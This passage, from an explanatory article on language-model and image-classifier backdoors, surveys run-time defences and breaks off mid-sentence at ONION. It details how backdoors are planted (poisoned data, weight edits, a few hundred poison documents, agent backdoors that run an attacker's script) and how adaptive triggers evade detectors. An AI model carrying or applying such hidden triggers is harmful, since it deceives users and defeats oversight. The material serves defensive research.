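# Run-time backdoor defences for generative language models, and whether outputs can be checked against inputs

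## What is a backdoor in a language model, and what is a run-time defence?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. An attacker plants the backdoor during training or by directly editing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure, a style or a topic. The payload is the output or behaviour that the attacker wants when the trigger is present. An input that contains the trigger is called a triggered input. All other inputs are called clean, and a backdoored model behaves normally on them. A run-time defence works on the inputs, outputs or internal states of a deployed model while the model is answering requests, and does not retrain it.

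Machine translation offers a simple example. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) trained English-to-German translation models on ordinary sentence pairs mixed with poisoned ones. For each poisoned pair, they inserted a rare token such as "cf" at a random place in the English sentence and replaced the correct translation with the same four-token malicious sentence. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, either a word or a piece of one. The resulting models translate well, but if "cf" appears anywhere in the English, they almost always output the malicious sentence, regardless of what the English means.

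### What the training does, and why a clean test misses it

Training on such a mixture gives the model two jobs at once. In the notation of Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, slightly simplified, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

Σ L(f(x; θ), y) + Σ L(f(x ⊕ τ; θ), t)

The left-hand sum runs over the clean pairs, where x is an English sentence and y is its correct translation. The model's output is f(x; θ), and L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the output moves away from the wanted one. The right-hand sum runs over the poisoned pairs, where τ is the trigger, x ⊕ τ is the sentence with the trigger added, and t is the payload. Sun and colleagues also weight the clean sum by λ and the poisoned sum by 1 − λ, so an attacker who controls training can trade good translation against a reliable payload.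 An attacker who has only slipped bad pairs into somebody else's data can't set λ, but doesn't really need to, because the developer minimises the whole expression without knowing that the right-hand sum is there.

A test on clean sentences measures only the left-hand sum. Training has lowered that sum about as much as honest training would have, and since no test sentence contains "cf", the test doesn't reveal the poisoned half of the objective. Sun and colleagues scored their models with BLEU, which measures how far a translation overlaps with a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. On the larger of their two translation datasets, a clean model scored 27.3. With one poisoned pair for every hundred clean ones, the score on clean sentences was 27.1, while on triggered sentences the overlap with the malicious sentence rose from 0 to 97.1. A buyer without a clean version of the model for comparison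 would have no reason to find a score of 27.1 suspicious.

A backdoor can make a model worse on clean inputs. Sun and colleagues also poisoned a dialogue model to give varied offensive replies, using one poisoned pair for every two clean ones, and its BLEU score on clean inputs fell from 1.86 to 1.25. Triggers also don't always work. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (Chen, Cheng and Huang, 2023) poisoned 0.2% of a translation model's training data so that the model would output a fascist slogan in German when it saw the surname "Brunson". In the best variant, the slogan appeared in 99.5% of cases when the name opened the sentence, in 28.5% when it closed the sentence, and in 53.3% of real tweets containing the name. A defender who tries the right trigger once, at the end of a sentence, may well see an ordinary translation.

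### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data. Developers scrape much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish, so the attacker in the running example could put up pages of parallel English and German text with "cf" scattered through the English. An attacker can also supply a finished model that already contains a backdoor. Many users lack the computing power to train their own model, so they take an open one or pay a third party to do the training, as Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Large Language Models*. An attacker can upload a backdoored translator to a public repository such as Hugging Face, as Omar (2023) describes in *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, and the backdoor may survive any further training by the victim. Attackers can also skip most of the training. Zhao and colleagues describe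 BadEdit, which treats the backdoor as a piece of knowledge to write into the model and changes only a small number of weights, using few poisoned samples.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, rather than a fixed percentage of the training text. Researchers used to assume a percentage, typically something like 0.1%, which suggested that large models would be harder to poison because 0.1% of a huge corpus is a lot of text. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the study in October 2025 with academic partners. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed in 100,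 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and extra runs with half and double the data for the two smaller sizes.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens, so the payload was gibberish. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns low probability to the tokens in a text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens, or roughly 420,000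 tokens. A share of 0.1% would have been about six hundred times as large.

The headline number comes from a narrow test. The payload was gibberish, which is crude and was chosen partly because it can be measured without further training. Anthropic wrote in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues did test a harmful payload, compliance with dangerous requests, but only by poisoning the later fine-tuning of two existing models, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, and for Llama this held even as the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switches the output from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly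 weakened the backdoor. The researchers did not check whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

A year later Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, took up that last question. They trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on a corpus in which 0.1% of the text was poisoned, then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts. When the trigger was a rare string planted in the surrounding text, the figure was 10.5%. The backdoor did not show up on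 clean benchmarks, where the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% before post-training and the unpoisoned one 58.3%.

Counting success over 32 attempts favours the attacker, though Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed agent does meet its trigger many times. The amount of poison matters more here. When they cut it to 2,500 documents, the rare-string attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So neither experiment shows that a few hundred documents can plant a dangerous behaviour that survives post-training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, a round of clean preference training switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (about 90) had made models comply with harmful requests in over 90% of triggered cases. The difference in survival may arise because preference training tends to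 discourage harmful compliance directly, whereas Hu and colleagues suggest that their clean training taught the agent to use tools without correcting the false rule it had absorbed. Someone who receives a finished model therefore can't assume that later training has removed any backdoor.

### Where a defender can step in

The earliest defence against a backdoor is to filter the data before training. For the translation model, the filter would look for sentence pairs in which the German has nothing to do with the English, or in which one German sentence keeps recurring. If a few documents are enough to plant a backdoor, the filter has to catch nearly all the poison. Hu and colleagues made that even harder by writing most of their effective poison as ordinary prose, such as a note on a software change, that merely states the rule linking trigger and payload. Anyone who didn't train the model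 also can't use this defence.

After training and before use, a defender can inspect or repair the model itself. Cheng and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, an attempt to decide whether a given model has a backdoor, from purification, which alters neurons, layers or weights to make the backdoor less sensitive. One way to diagnose is trigger inversion, which reconstructs an unknown trigger by searching for inputs that activate the backdoor. With the translator, a defender would search for a short string that makes many unrelated English sentences come out as the same German one. These methods require access to the weights, or at least a great many queries, and the search must cover the right sort of trigger.

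The remaining option is to defend at run time, when the defender doesn't need to know whether the model has a backdoor, only to notice when one fires or disrupt the trigger before it can. The system can refuse a suspicious request, or delete a suspected trigger from the sentence and translate again. Hu and colleagues consider run-time monitoring more practical for agents because, whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually issue a particular command, which a monitor can block. A translation model's payload is a German sentence instead of a command, and no list of forbidden sentences would cover everything an attacker might choose. Cheng and colleagues observe that work on defences has concentrated on models that assign labels and neglected those that write text. A run-time defence leaves the backdoor in the model, so it has to run on every request for as long as the model is in service.

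A run-time defender's options depend on what they have access to. A customer of an online translation service sees only the English text they send and the German text they get back, but they can delete words or rephrase the sentence and compare the translations. Some services also return token probabilities, the probability that the model gave each token it wrote, and these might be unusually high for a memorised payload. Whoever hosts the model can read its internal states, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. A defender with clean examples, meaning inputs known to be free of the trigger, can measure the model's normal behaviour and use it to set a threshold for what counts as suspicious. A defender can also use a second model to check the first. Sun and colleagues trained one on clean data to translate German into English, and used it to calculate how probable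 the English input was given the German output. Each extra resource brings an assumption. Clean examples have to come from somewhere other than the suspect data, and a second model trained on the same poisoned corpus may have the same backdoor.

The word "adaptive" causes confusion in this field because it describes both defences and attacks. An adaptive defence is a run-time defence that changes its response, threshold or repair according to the inputs it receives. For example, a translation filter might tighten its threshold after a run of suspicious requests. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. If the attacker knows that the filter looks for rare tokens, they will use a common surname as the trigger. An adaptive defence can still fail against an adaptive attack, and a paper that reports an adaptive defence has not necessarily tested it against such attacks.

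### Similarity, success and false alarms

Much of the work on comparing texts by meaning relies on embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a text in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, so the result depends only on their directions. It ranges from −1 to 1. For example, the result is 24/25, or 0.96, for the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, and comparing an English sentence with a German one requires an embedding model trained to place both languages in the same space. An alignment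 score is a number that measures how well an output matches its input in meaning. The term is unrelated here to the alignment of AI with human values.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. For a model that assigns labels, this is a simple count. For generated text, researchers have to decide what counts as producing the payload, and their criteria vary. Chen and colleagues accepted any output that contained the slogan, even with other words around it, and Hu and colleagues accepted any run that contained the download command. Success rates from different papers are therefore often not comparable. A defence should lower the rate without changing performance on clean inputs.

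The false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that a defence wrongly flags or alters. A stricter threshold catches more triggered inputs but also flags more clean ones. Even a low rate can produce mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. One check that Sun and colleagues tried deletes words one at a time and flags a sentence if the translation changes a lot. On their smaller translation dataset, it found the rare-token trigger in 97% of triggered sentences and wrongly flagged 2% of clean ones. Their test sets held equal numbers of triggered and clean sentences. If only one request in 10,000 carried the trigger, the same check would raise about 200 false alarms for every real one.

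## How do run-time defences protect image classifiers?

An image classifier returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as the ten digits or 43 kinds of traffic sign. A backdoor's payload is usually one wrong label, called the target label, and its trigger is often a small pattern in the picture. A trigger that works on every picture is useful to the attacker, but it also gives the defender something to look for, because when the trigger is present, the model's answer no longer depends on the rest of the picture.

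### Blending the input with clean images

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", overlays other images on an input and checks whether the model's prediction changes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) illustrate it with MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They stamped a square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training digits and relabelled those digits as 7. The resulting model classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of digits with the square as 7. They then overlaid a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 separately on a clean 8, and the prediction changed with each overlay. When they did the same to an 8 with the square, the prediction was 7 every time.

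At run time, STRIP copies each incoming image N times and blends each copy with a different image, drawn at random from a small clean set. The model classifies all the blends. For each one, STRIP computes the entropy of the model's probabilities,

H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability of label i and the sum runs over all the labels. It averages H over the N blends and flags the image if the average is at or below a boundary. The defender needs the model's probabilities and some clean images, but no access to the weights.

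Entropy measures, in bits, how evenly the probabilities are spread. If a ten-class model gives every label a probability of 0.1, H reaches its maximum of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If it gives two labels a probability of 0.5 each, H is 1 bit. If it gives the target label 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, H is about 0.11 bits. If it gives the target label a probability of 1 on every blend, the average entropy is 0.

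STRIP measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each blend, which is not quite what the digit example suggests. It calculates the entropy of each blend separately and then averages, so ten blends confidently classified as ten different digits would also score close to 0. The method works because two overlaid clean pictures tend to produce an uncertain prediction, while a trigger produces a confident one. Real clean images also score far below the maximum. In Gao and colleagues' tests, they averaged about 1 bit on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), 0.53 on GTSRB (German traffic signs) and only about 0.2 on MNIST.

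The defender sets the boundary from clean images alone. Gao and colleagues assume that clean scores follow a normal distribution, and set the boundary so that 1% of them should fall below it. For one CIFAR-10 model, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, which gives 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27, though they used 0.28. Each model gets its own boundary, which stays fixed once set, so STRIP is not an adaptive defence.

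Gao and colleagues ran STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger, using 100 blends per image. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, it missed no triggered images at a false alarm rate of 1%, or even 0.5%. With one of the CIFAR-10 triggers, the lowest clean score was 0.029 bits and the highest triggered score was below a hundred-millionth of a bit. MNIST was harder because clean digits also scored low, which left less room to tell them from triggered ones. At a false alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the square trigger, and the defender had to accept 3% false alarms to bring that below 1%. The paper's headline figure, under 1% missed at 1% false alarms, is therefore an average that not every trigger meets.

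STRIP worked against both large and faint triggers. It caught every image that had a translucent Hello Kitty picture laid over all of it, and missed only 0.1% when the attacker made a small trigger 90% transparent. It is also fairly fast. For the traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and STRIP added 6.1 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6.

### Triggers that do not survive blending

An attacker could try to evade STRIP with a trigger that stops working when the image is blended with another. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger designed to work on only seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 12.4% of images of trucks, one of the other three classes. They concluded that STRIP appears to be ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has triggered examples to compare. Presumably a blend that is half truck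 no longer looks enough like one of the seven classes, so the model's prediction becomes uncertain.

They also designed an adaptive attack on STRIP. They blended triggered images with clean ones, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training data. The backdoor still worked on 99.95% of triggered images, and the scores of clean and triggered images now overlapped. But the training also made the model's predictions uncertain for every blend, so clean images scored above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum. A defender who measured clean images when setting the boundary would notice this. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports avoiding this rise with extra training terms that made the two sets of scores nearly identical, though attack success and clean accuracy fell by a few points.

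Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, gave up the universal trigger altogether. They trained a second network, the generator, to look at each picture and draw a trigger for that picture alone. The generator and the classifier learn together. One time in ten, the classifier sees a picture with its own trigger and has to give the target label. One time in ten, it sees a picture with a trigger drawn for a different picture, and has to give the correct label. The rest of the time it sees clean pictures. Training also includes the penalty

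‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

where g(x) is the trigger for picture x. The penalty is large when two different pictures get similar triggers, and without it the generator would settle on one pattern for everything.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.32% of pictures carrying their own triggers. When a picture carried another picture's trigger, the model still gave the right label 88.16% of the time. On traffic signs, the figures were 99.84% and 96.80%. This undermines STRIP because a blended picture is no longer the one the trigger was made for, and the model was trained to ignore triggers that don't match. Nguyen and Tran report that their models evade both STRIP and Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method. Neural Cleanse looks for one small pattern that makes the model give every picture the same label, and these models have no such pattern. However, the attacker must run the generator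 on every picture they want misclassified, so they can't use one printed sticker on any road sign.

### Masking and restoring parts of the image

STRIP can flag an image, but it can't identify what the image shows. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Kill it with FIRE* that this is not good enough for a self-driving car, which can't ignore a road sign just because somebody has put a sticker on it. Some defences therefore try to recover the right label.

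One crude defence is to blur the whole image, hoping to remove the trigger while keeping the content recognisable. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, found that a strong blur cut accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93.3% to 63.6%. Their method tries to find the trigger and replace only that part of the image. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing pieces of images. The autoencoder divides the image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and can restore the general content even when three quarters of them are hidden. Because the trigger is unrelated to the content, a restored patch is unlikely to contain it.

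The defence hides a random 75% of the image's patches, restores them and runs the suspect model on the result to get a label. It repeats this many times and gives each patch two scores. The first is higher the less the restored patch looks like the original, and the second is higher the more often the label changed when the patch was hidden. The first score is better at finding large, complex triggers, and the second is better at finding small ones.

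Both scores are noisy at first, so the defence refines them ten times. Each time, it restores only a group of high-scoring patches, preferring adjacent ones because most triggers are continuous shapes. If the label changes, it raises the scores of those patches and lowers those of the other suspect patches. If the label stays the same, it does the opposite. Finally, it restores the patches whose scores exceed a series of thresholds, merges the results into one image and uses the model's label for that image. It raises the thresholds if they would replace more than a quarter of the image. The defence is adaptive in that sense, but it uses no information from earlier images.

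This defence needs only the model's output labels, not its probabilities or weights, and it works without clean examples from the task or any prior sign of a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, averaged over several triggers, the larger of the two autoencoders that Sun, Pang and colleagues tried raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.9% to 91.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93.3% to 92.7%.

The defence worked less well on larger photographs with more classes. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 69.5%, and to 59.0% with the smaller autoencoder. A service that ran this defence on every request would lose more than one in eight of its correct answers on clean images to guard against a trigger that most users never send. The paper's claim that the method purifies triggered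 images without compromising clean ones holds up much better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

The input-aware backdoor loses much of its advantage here, because the defence looks for the trigger within a single picture and does not rely on the trigger working in other pictures. With the smaller autoencoder, the attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.7% to 21.4% on traffic signs. The method assumes that the trigger occupies a small part of the picture. A faint pattern or distortion across the entire image leaves no clean region from which to restore the rest, and Sun, Pang and colleagues left such triggers to future work.

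### Using triggered inputs to repair the model

A defender can also use incoming attacks to locate the backdoor in the network. Guan, Liang and He (2023), in *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing*, start with a batch of 100 unlabelled test images, about ten of which contain the trigger. For each image, they switch off the neurons that respond to it most strongly, except those that matter to the model's predictions in general, and count how many predictions change across the whole batch. If the image has the trigger, these neurons are likely to include those that carry the backdoor, so the other triggered images lose their target label too and the count is high. They treat the six images with the highest counts as triggered.

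The repair then uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides the credit for a result among the players. Here the players are neurons. The method removes neurons in a random order, notes how much performance changes as each one goes, and averages over many orders:

φᵢ = E[V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

V is the network's performance, S is the set of neurons still present when neuron i is removed, and E is the average over the orders of removal. Guan and colleagues compute each neuron's contribution to attack success, using the six suspect images, and to ordinary accuracy, using the whole batch. Because the images have no labels, they use the model's original predictions as labels. They then permanently remove the neurons that contribute a lot to the attack and little to accuracy.

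Across seven attacks on a CIFAR-10 model, the repair reduced the average attack success rate from 88.18% to 2.32%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.31% to 89.67%. It also worked on the input-aware backdoor, reducing attack success from 90.61% to 1.97%. That backdoor's triggers differ from image to image, but they evidently depend on some of the same neurons.

The repair depends on accurate detection. When Guan and colleagues used an existing detector, TeCo, on a different network design, it did no better than chance at picking out triggered images, and the average attack success rate after repair was still 65.59%. When only 1% of images contained the trigger, the defence had to combine two detectors and pool 20 batches, by which time an attacker who needs only one success may well have had it. Clean accuracy also dropped to 84.50%.

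This method requires access to the model's weights, or at least the ability to switch off neurons. It adapts to the particular attack but permanently alters the model, so it is a borderline run-time defence. After the repair, the model processes later images at normal speed.

### Correcting internal states as the model runs

FIRE, published in February 2026, changes the numbers that pass between the network's layers without changing its weights. Ahlers and colleagues assume that a trigger shifts these numbers in roughly the same direction for every picture, in at least one layer. A defender who knows the shift can subtract it and let the remaining layers finish the classification.

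To check the idea, they tested it with a known trigger. They took 100 pictures, each with and without the trigger, and averaged the difference in the network's activations at each of five points. Subtracting this average restored the correct label very well if they chose the right point. In 10 of 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network, accuracy on triggered pictures came within one percentage point of clean accuracy. The best point varied with the attack. Simple patches were easy to remove early in the network, while the input-aware backdoor needed a correction near the end. That backdoor also left the largest gap, with 84.10% accuracy on triggered traffic signs compared with a clean accuracy of 97.51%.

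A real defender doesn't have such pairs. FIRE therefore assumes that a separate detector has already flagged some inputs, and estimates the shift b at each layer from them:

b = ½(m − c) + ½(m − a)

Here m is the average internal state of the flagged pictures so far, c is the average for about 100 clean pictures, and a is the average for blurred and recoloured copies of the flagged pictures. The second half of the formula is based on the assumption that these changes damage the trigger more than the content. FIRE updates b with every flagged picture, subtracts it at the earliest layer first, and returns the first label that differs from the original. If no correction changes the label, FIRE keeps the original.

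With the first flagged picture, m is just that picture's own internal state. Subtracting b then leaves a point halfway between the clean average and the blurred copy, so half of what the later layers receive is unrelated to the picture. Accuracy on triggered pictures was correspondingly low at first, averaging 21.83% on CIFAR-10 at the first flagged picture and 72.78% at the tenth. FIRE is the only one of these defences that keeps learning from one input to the next while it runs, but more examples didn't always help. In three of the 21 combinations, all on traffic signs, accuracy was lower at the tenth picture than at the first. For the input-aware backdoor, it fell from 71.20% to 61.89%.

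By the tenth picture, FIRE did better in all 21 combinations than ZIP, a defence that cleans the image with a generative model. FIRE took between 11 and 27 milliseconds per picture, compared with about one and a half seconds for ZIP. Its advantage was less consistent over ShrinkPad, a much simpler defence that shrinks the picture and pads the edges in 3 to 5 milliseconds. Against one attack on traffic signs, ShrinkPad reached 91.73% and FIRE 76.37%, but FIRE did better in most of the other cases.

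Ahlers and colleagues also tested FIRE with an imperfect detector. When 20% of the flagged pictures were clean, average accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 pictures at the tenth position fell only from 72.78% to 68.52%. That figure excludes the harm to the clean pictures. FIRE accepts the first correction that changes the label, which makes sense if the original label is wrong, but a clean picture flagged by mistake probably already had the right label. The upstream detector's false alarm rate therefore matters more than this test suggests.

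### Does adapting make a defence harder to beat?

Three of these four defences adjust to the inputs they receive. The best evidence on whether this makes them stronger comes from research on adversarial examples, not backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters slightly so that a model gets it wrong, even though nobody tampered with the model's training. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) took nine published defences that either clean the input or adjust the model during classification, and attacked each one with full knowledge of how it worked.

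None of the nine defences improved significantly on good static defences, which stay the same for every input. The original papers all overstated how well their defences held up, and four of the defences weakened a model that was already robust. They also made classification between 2 and 518 times slower. The defence most like FIRE adds corrections to a network's internal states. Its designers reported 34.5% accuracy under attack, but Croce and colleagues measured 5.6%.

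One of the overestimates came from a quirk in the attack software. The defence's designers had altered pictures to fool the static model and then tested the defended model on them. When the software fails to fool the static model, it returns the original picture, and this happened often because the static model was quite robust. Most of the supposed attacks were therefore unaltered pictures. With properly altered ones, the defended model's accuracy fell from the reported 57.76% to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% of the static model on its own.

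These numbers don't apply to backdoors, because someone making an adversarial example can search for a new alteration against the deployed system, whereas a backdoor attacker has to choose a trigger, or a way of generating triggers, during training. But backdoor defences also need to be tested against attackers who know about them. Gao and colleagues tried one such attack on STRIP, and a later attack did better. The main experiments on the three repairing defences use attacks that other researchers had already published, so the reported success rates are for attacks that weren't designed to beat those defences.

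### What these methods need from an image

STRIP works only on inputs that can be blended. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel produces an image that the model can process and that contains features of both.

The repairing methods depend more on being able to change pixels slightly without changing what the picture shows. A patch of sky still looks like sky if an autoencoder restores it in slightly the wrong blue, and a road sign should still look like a road sign after FIRE blurs it. Small changes matter more in faces. Sun, Pang and colleagues found that cleaning entire face images with a generative model hurt recognition, probably because it altered the fine details that distinguish one person from another.

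All four methods also rely on a short, fixed list of labels. STRIP can compute an entropy because the model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the repairing methods only check whether the label has changed. None of the methods needs a way to tell whether two different answers mean the same thing. For text, Gao and colleagues suggested replacing random words instead of blending, but left the experiment to future work.

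## Why are triggers in text so hard to find?

Trigger inversion works on images partly because a pixel is a number. A defender can add random noise to a batch of pictures and calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make a suspected target label slightly more probable. They adjust all the pixels slightly in that direction and repeat, and every step produces a valid picture. If the model has a simple backdoor, something close to the trigger may emerge.

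Text can't be changed in small steps, because a language model has a fixed vocabulary with no token halfway between "cat" and "castle". The model converts each token into a vector, called the token's embedding, and a defender can calculate a gradient for that vector. But moving the embedding of "cat" a little way in the direction given by the gradient produces a vector that belongs to no token, so nobody could type it.

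### How long a blind search would take

Without a gradient to follow, the defender could try every possible string, but the search time grows quickly with the trigger's length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 queries a second, testing every single token would take 50 seconds and every ordered pair about a month. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, ordered three-token triggers, which would take about 4,000 years to test, and four-token triggers would take nearly 200 million years. Many current models have larger vocabularies. Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, for example, have about 151,000 tokens, which raises the three-token search to roughly 110,000 years.

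One query may not be enough to test a candidate trigger. Some triggers, like the surname "Brunson", often fail at the end of a sentence, so a defender would have to try each candidate in several positions and sentences. They would also have to recognise the payload when it appeared, which is harder than noticing a change in a classifier's label.

In other ways the count is too pessimistic. It assumes that exactly one string works, that a near miss looks the same as a complete miss, and that the defender has no idea where to start. If any of these assumptions is false, the search gets shorter, sometimes by a lot.

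### Searching with blended words

A defender can get a usable gradient by letting each position in the trigger hold a blend of tokens during the search:

v = Σ pᵢ eᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and pᵢ is its share of the blend. The shares are positive and add up to 1. The defender adjusts the scores zᵢ. A small change in a score makes a small change in v, so the defender can follow the gradient as they would with pixels. The temperature T controls how evenly the shares are spread. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.1, the top token's share is above 0.9999.

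The search may end on a blend that matches no real word. Suppose a blend of 40% "cat", 35% "seven" and 25% "although" reliably produces the target label. The model was never trained on such blends, so its response to this one is a poor guide to its response to any of the three words. Replacing the blend with "cat" may eliminate the effect.

PICCOLO and DBS, two inversion methods from 2022, deal with this in different ways. PICCOLO blends whole words, picks out those with the largest shares as possible trigger words, and then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them. DBS lowers the temperature during the search, which pushes each blend towards a single token, and raises it again if the search gets stuck. Neither method is guaranteed to find the real trigger.

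In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) start their search from three exclamation marks and use the gradient only to shortlist tokens that might help at each position. The method keeps the tokens that improve the result, makes a batch of random single-token swaps from them, and continues from the best one. Every candidate is therefore a string that somebody could type.

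To search for a trigger, a defender also needs a target output. PICCOLO and DBS are designed for classifiers, so the defender can take each label in turn and look for a string that makes the model choose it. A model that writes text has no list of possible payloads. Li and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. Their method looks for a string that makes the model's output on a harmful request resemble its output on harmless ones. This assumption would not help find a backdoor that makes a translator insert a slogan. Li and colleagues also borrowed the technique from research on jailbreaks, where it finds strings that make models without any backdoor comply, so finding such a string does not prove that the model has a backdoor.

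BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. According to Hasan and Hossain's *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), it tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of a payload, then repeatedly adds the tokens that the model considers most probable on average over a range of harmless prompts. In a backdoored model, each token of a memorised payload strongly predicts the next one, even without the trigger. Only the first token requires a full pass through the vocabulary, so the computation doesn't multiply with every extra token. However, the method depends on the payload being more or less fixed, and an attacker can weaken these predictions by training the model on harmless answers that contain parts of the payload.

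### What a trigger can be

The count above covers only triggers made of particular tokens in a particular order. The simplest is a rare inserted word such as "cf". A fixed sentence also counts, but ten tokens allow about 10⁴⁷ combinations. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that part of the sentence can be enough to activate the backdoor, so the defender may not need to find all of it.

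Some triggers contain no fixed string. An attacker can rewrite sentences to fit a grammatical template, such as always opening with a subordinate clause, or to imitate the style of the Bible. No single token is essential to these triggers, so the defender would have to search over ways of rewriting a sentence instead of trying strings one by one, and nobody has a complete list of such rewrites.

Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *AdvBDGen*, went further and trained a language model to write a different paraphrase for each prompt. They used an embedding model to measure how well each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and trained a strong detector (7 billion parameters) and a weak one (1.1 billion) to tell paraphrases from originals. The generator scored highly when its paraphrase kept the meaning and the strong detector recognised it but the weak one didn't. Without the weak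 detector, the generator inserted the same string into every prompt.

One attack plants the backdoor through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer. The attacker replaces some prompts with paraphrases and swaps the labels on the two answers, so that the model learns to prefer the harmful one. Poisoning 3% of the data was enough to plant the backdoor. The trigger has many variants, so a defender who finds one paraphrase and trains the model to ignore it has not removed the others.

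In the version of their paper published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Pathmanathan and colleagues report that the attack does no better than a fixed phrase against latent adversarial training. This defence disturbs the model's internal states during training, so defenders can use it without knowing the trigger. The researchers also found that simply rephrasing prompts in an informal style made an unreliable trigger when they poisoned little data. If a trigger is too subtle for a defender to find, the victim model may not be able to learn it either, which is why the researchers needed the strong detector.

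An attacker can also add a new sentence, written by a language model, to each input. The backdoored model then learns to respond to some regularity in how that language model writes. A defender who recovers one of these sentences has only one example, and the next triggered input will contain a different sentence.

With a topic trigger, the attacker doesn't need to alter the text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Countless sentences would activate this backdoor, but an ordinary question about the books doesn't, so a defender could ask about them without finding it. Another of their backdoors activates only when the user both claims a position in the US federal government and asks for a view on policy.

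Triggers can also lie outside the user's message. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists the content of an email or web page, the presence of a particular tool, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Someone testing the model in a chat window would never present it with most of these.

### Removing words that do not fit

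ONION, published in 2021, is a run-time defence that doesn't try to find the trigger in advance. It uses GPT-2, a small language model, to calculate the perplexity of the incoming sentence, and then calculates it again with each word removed in turn. The suspicion score of word i is

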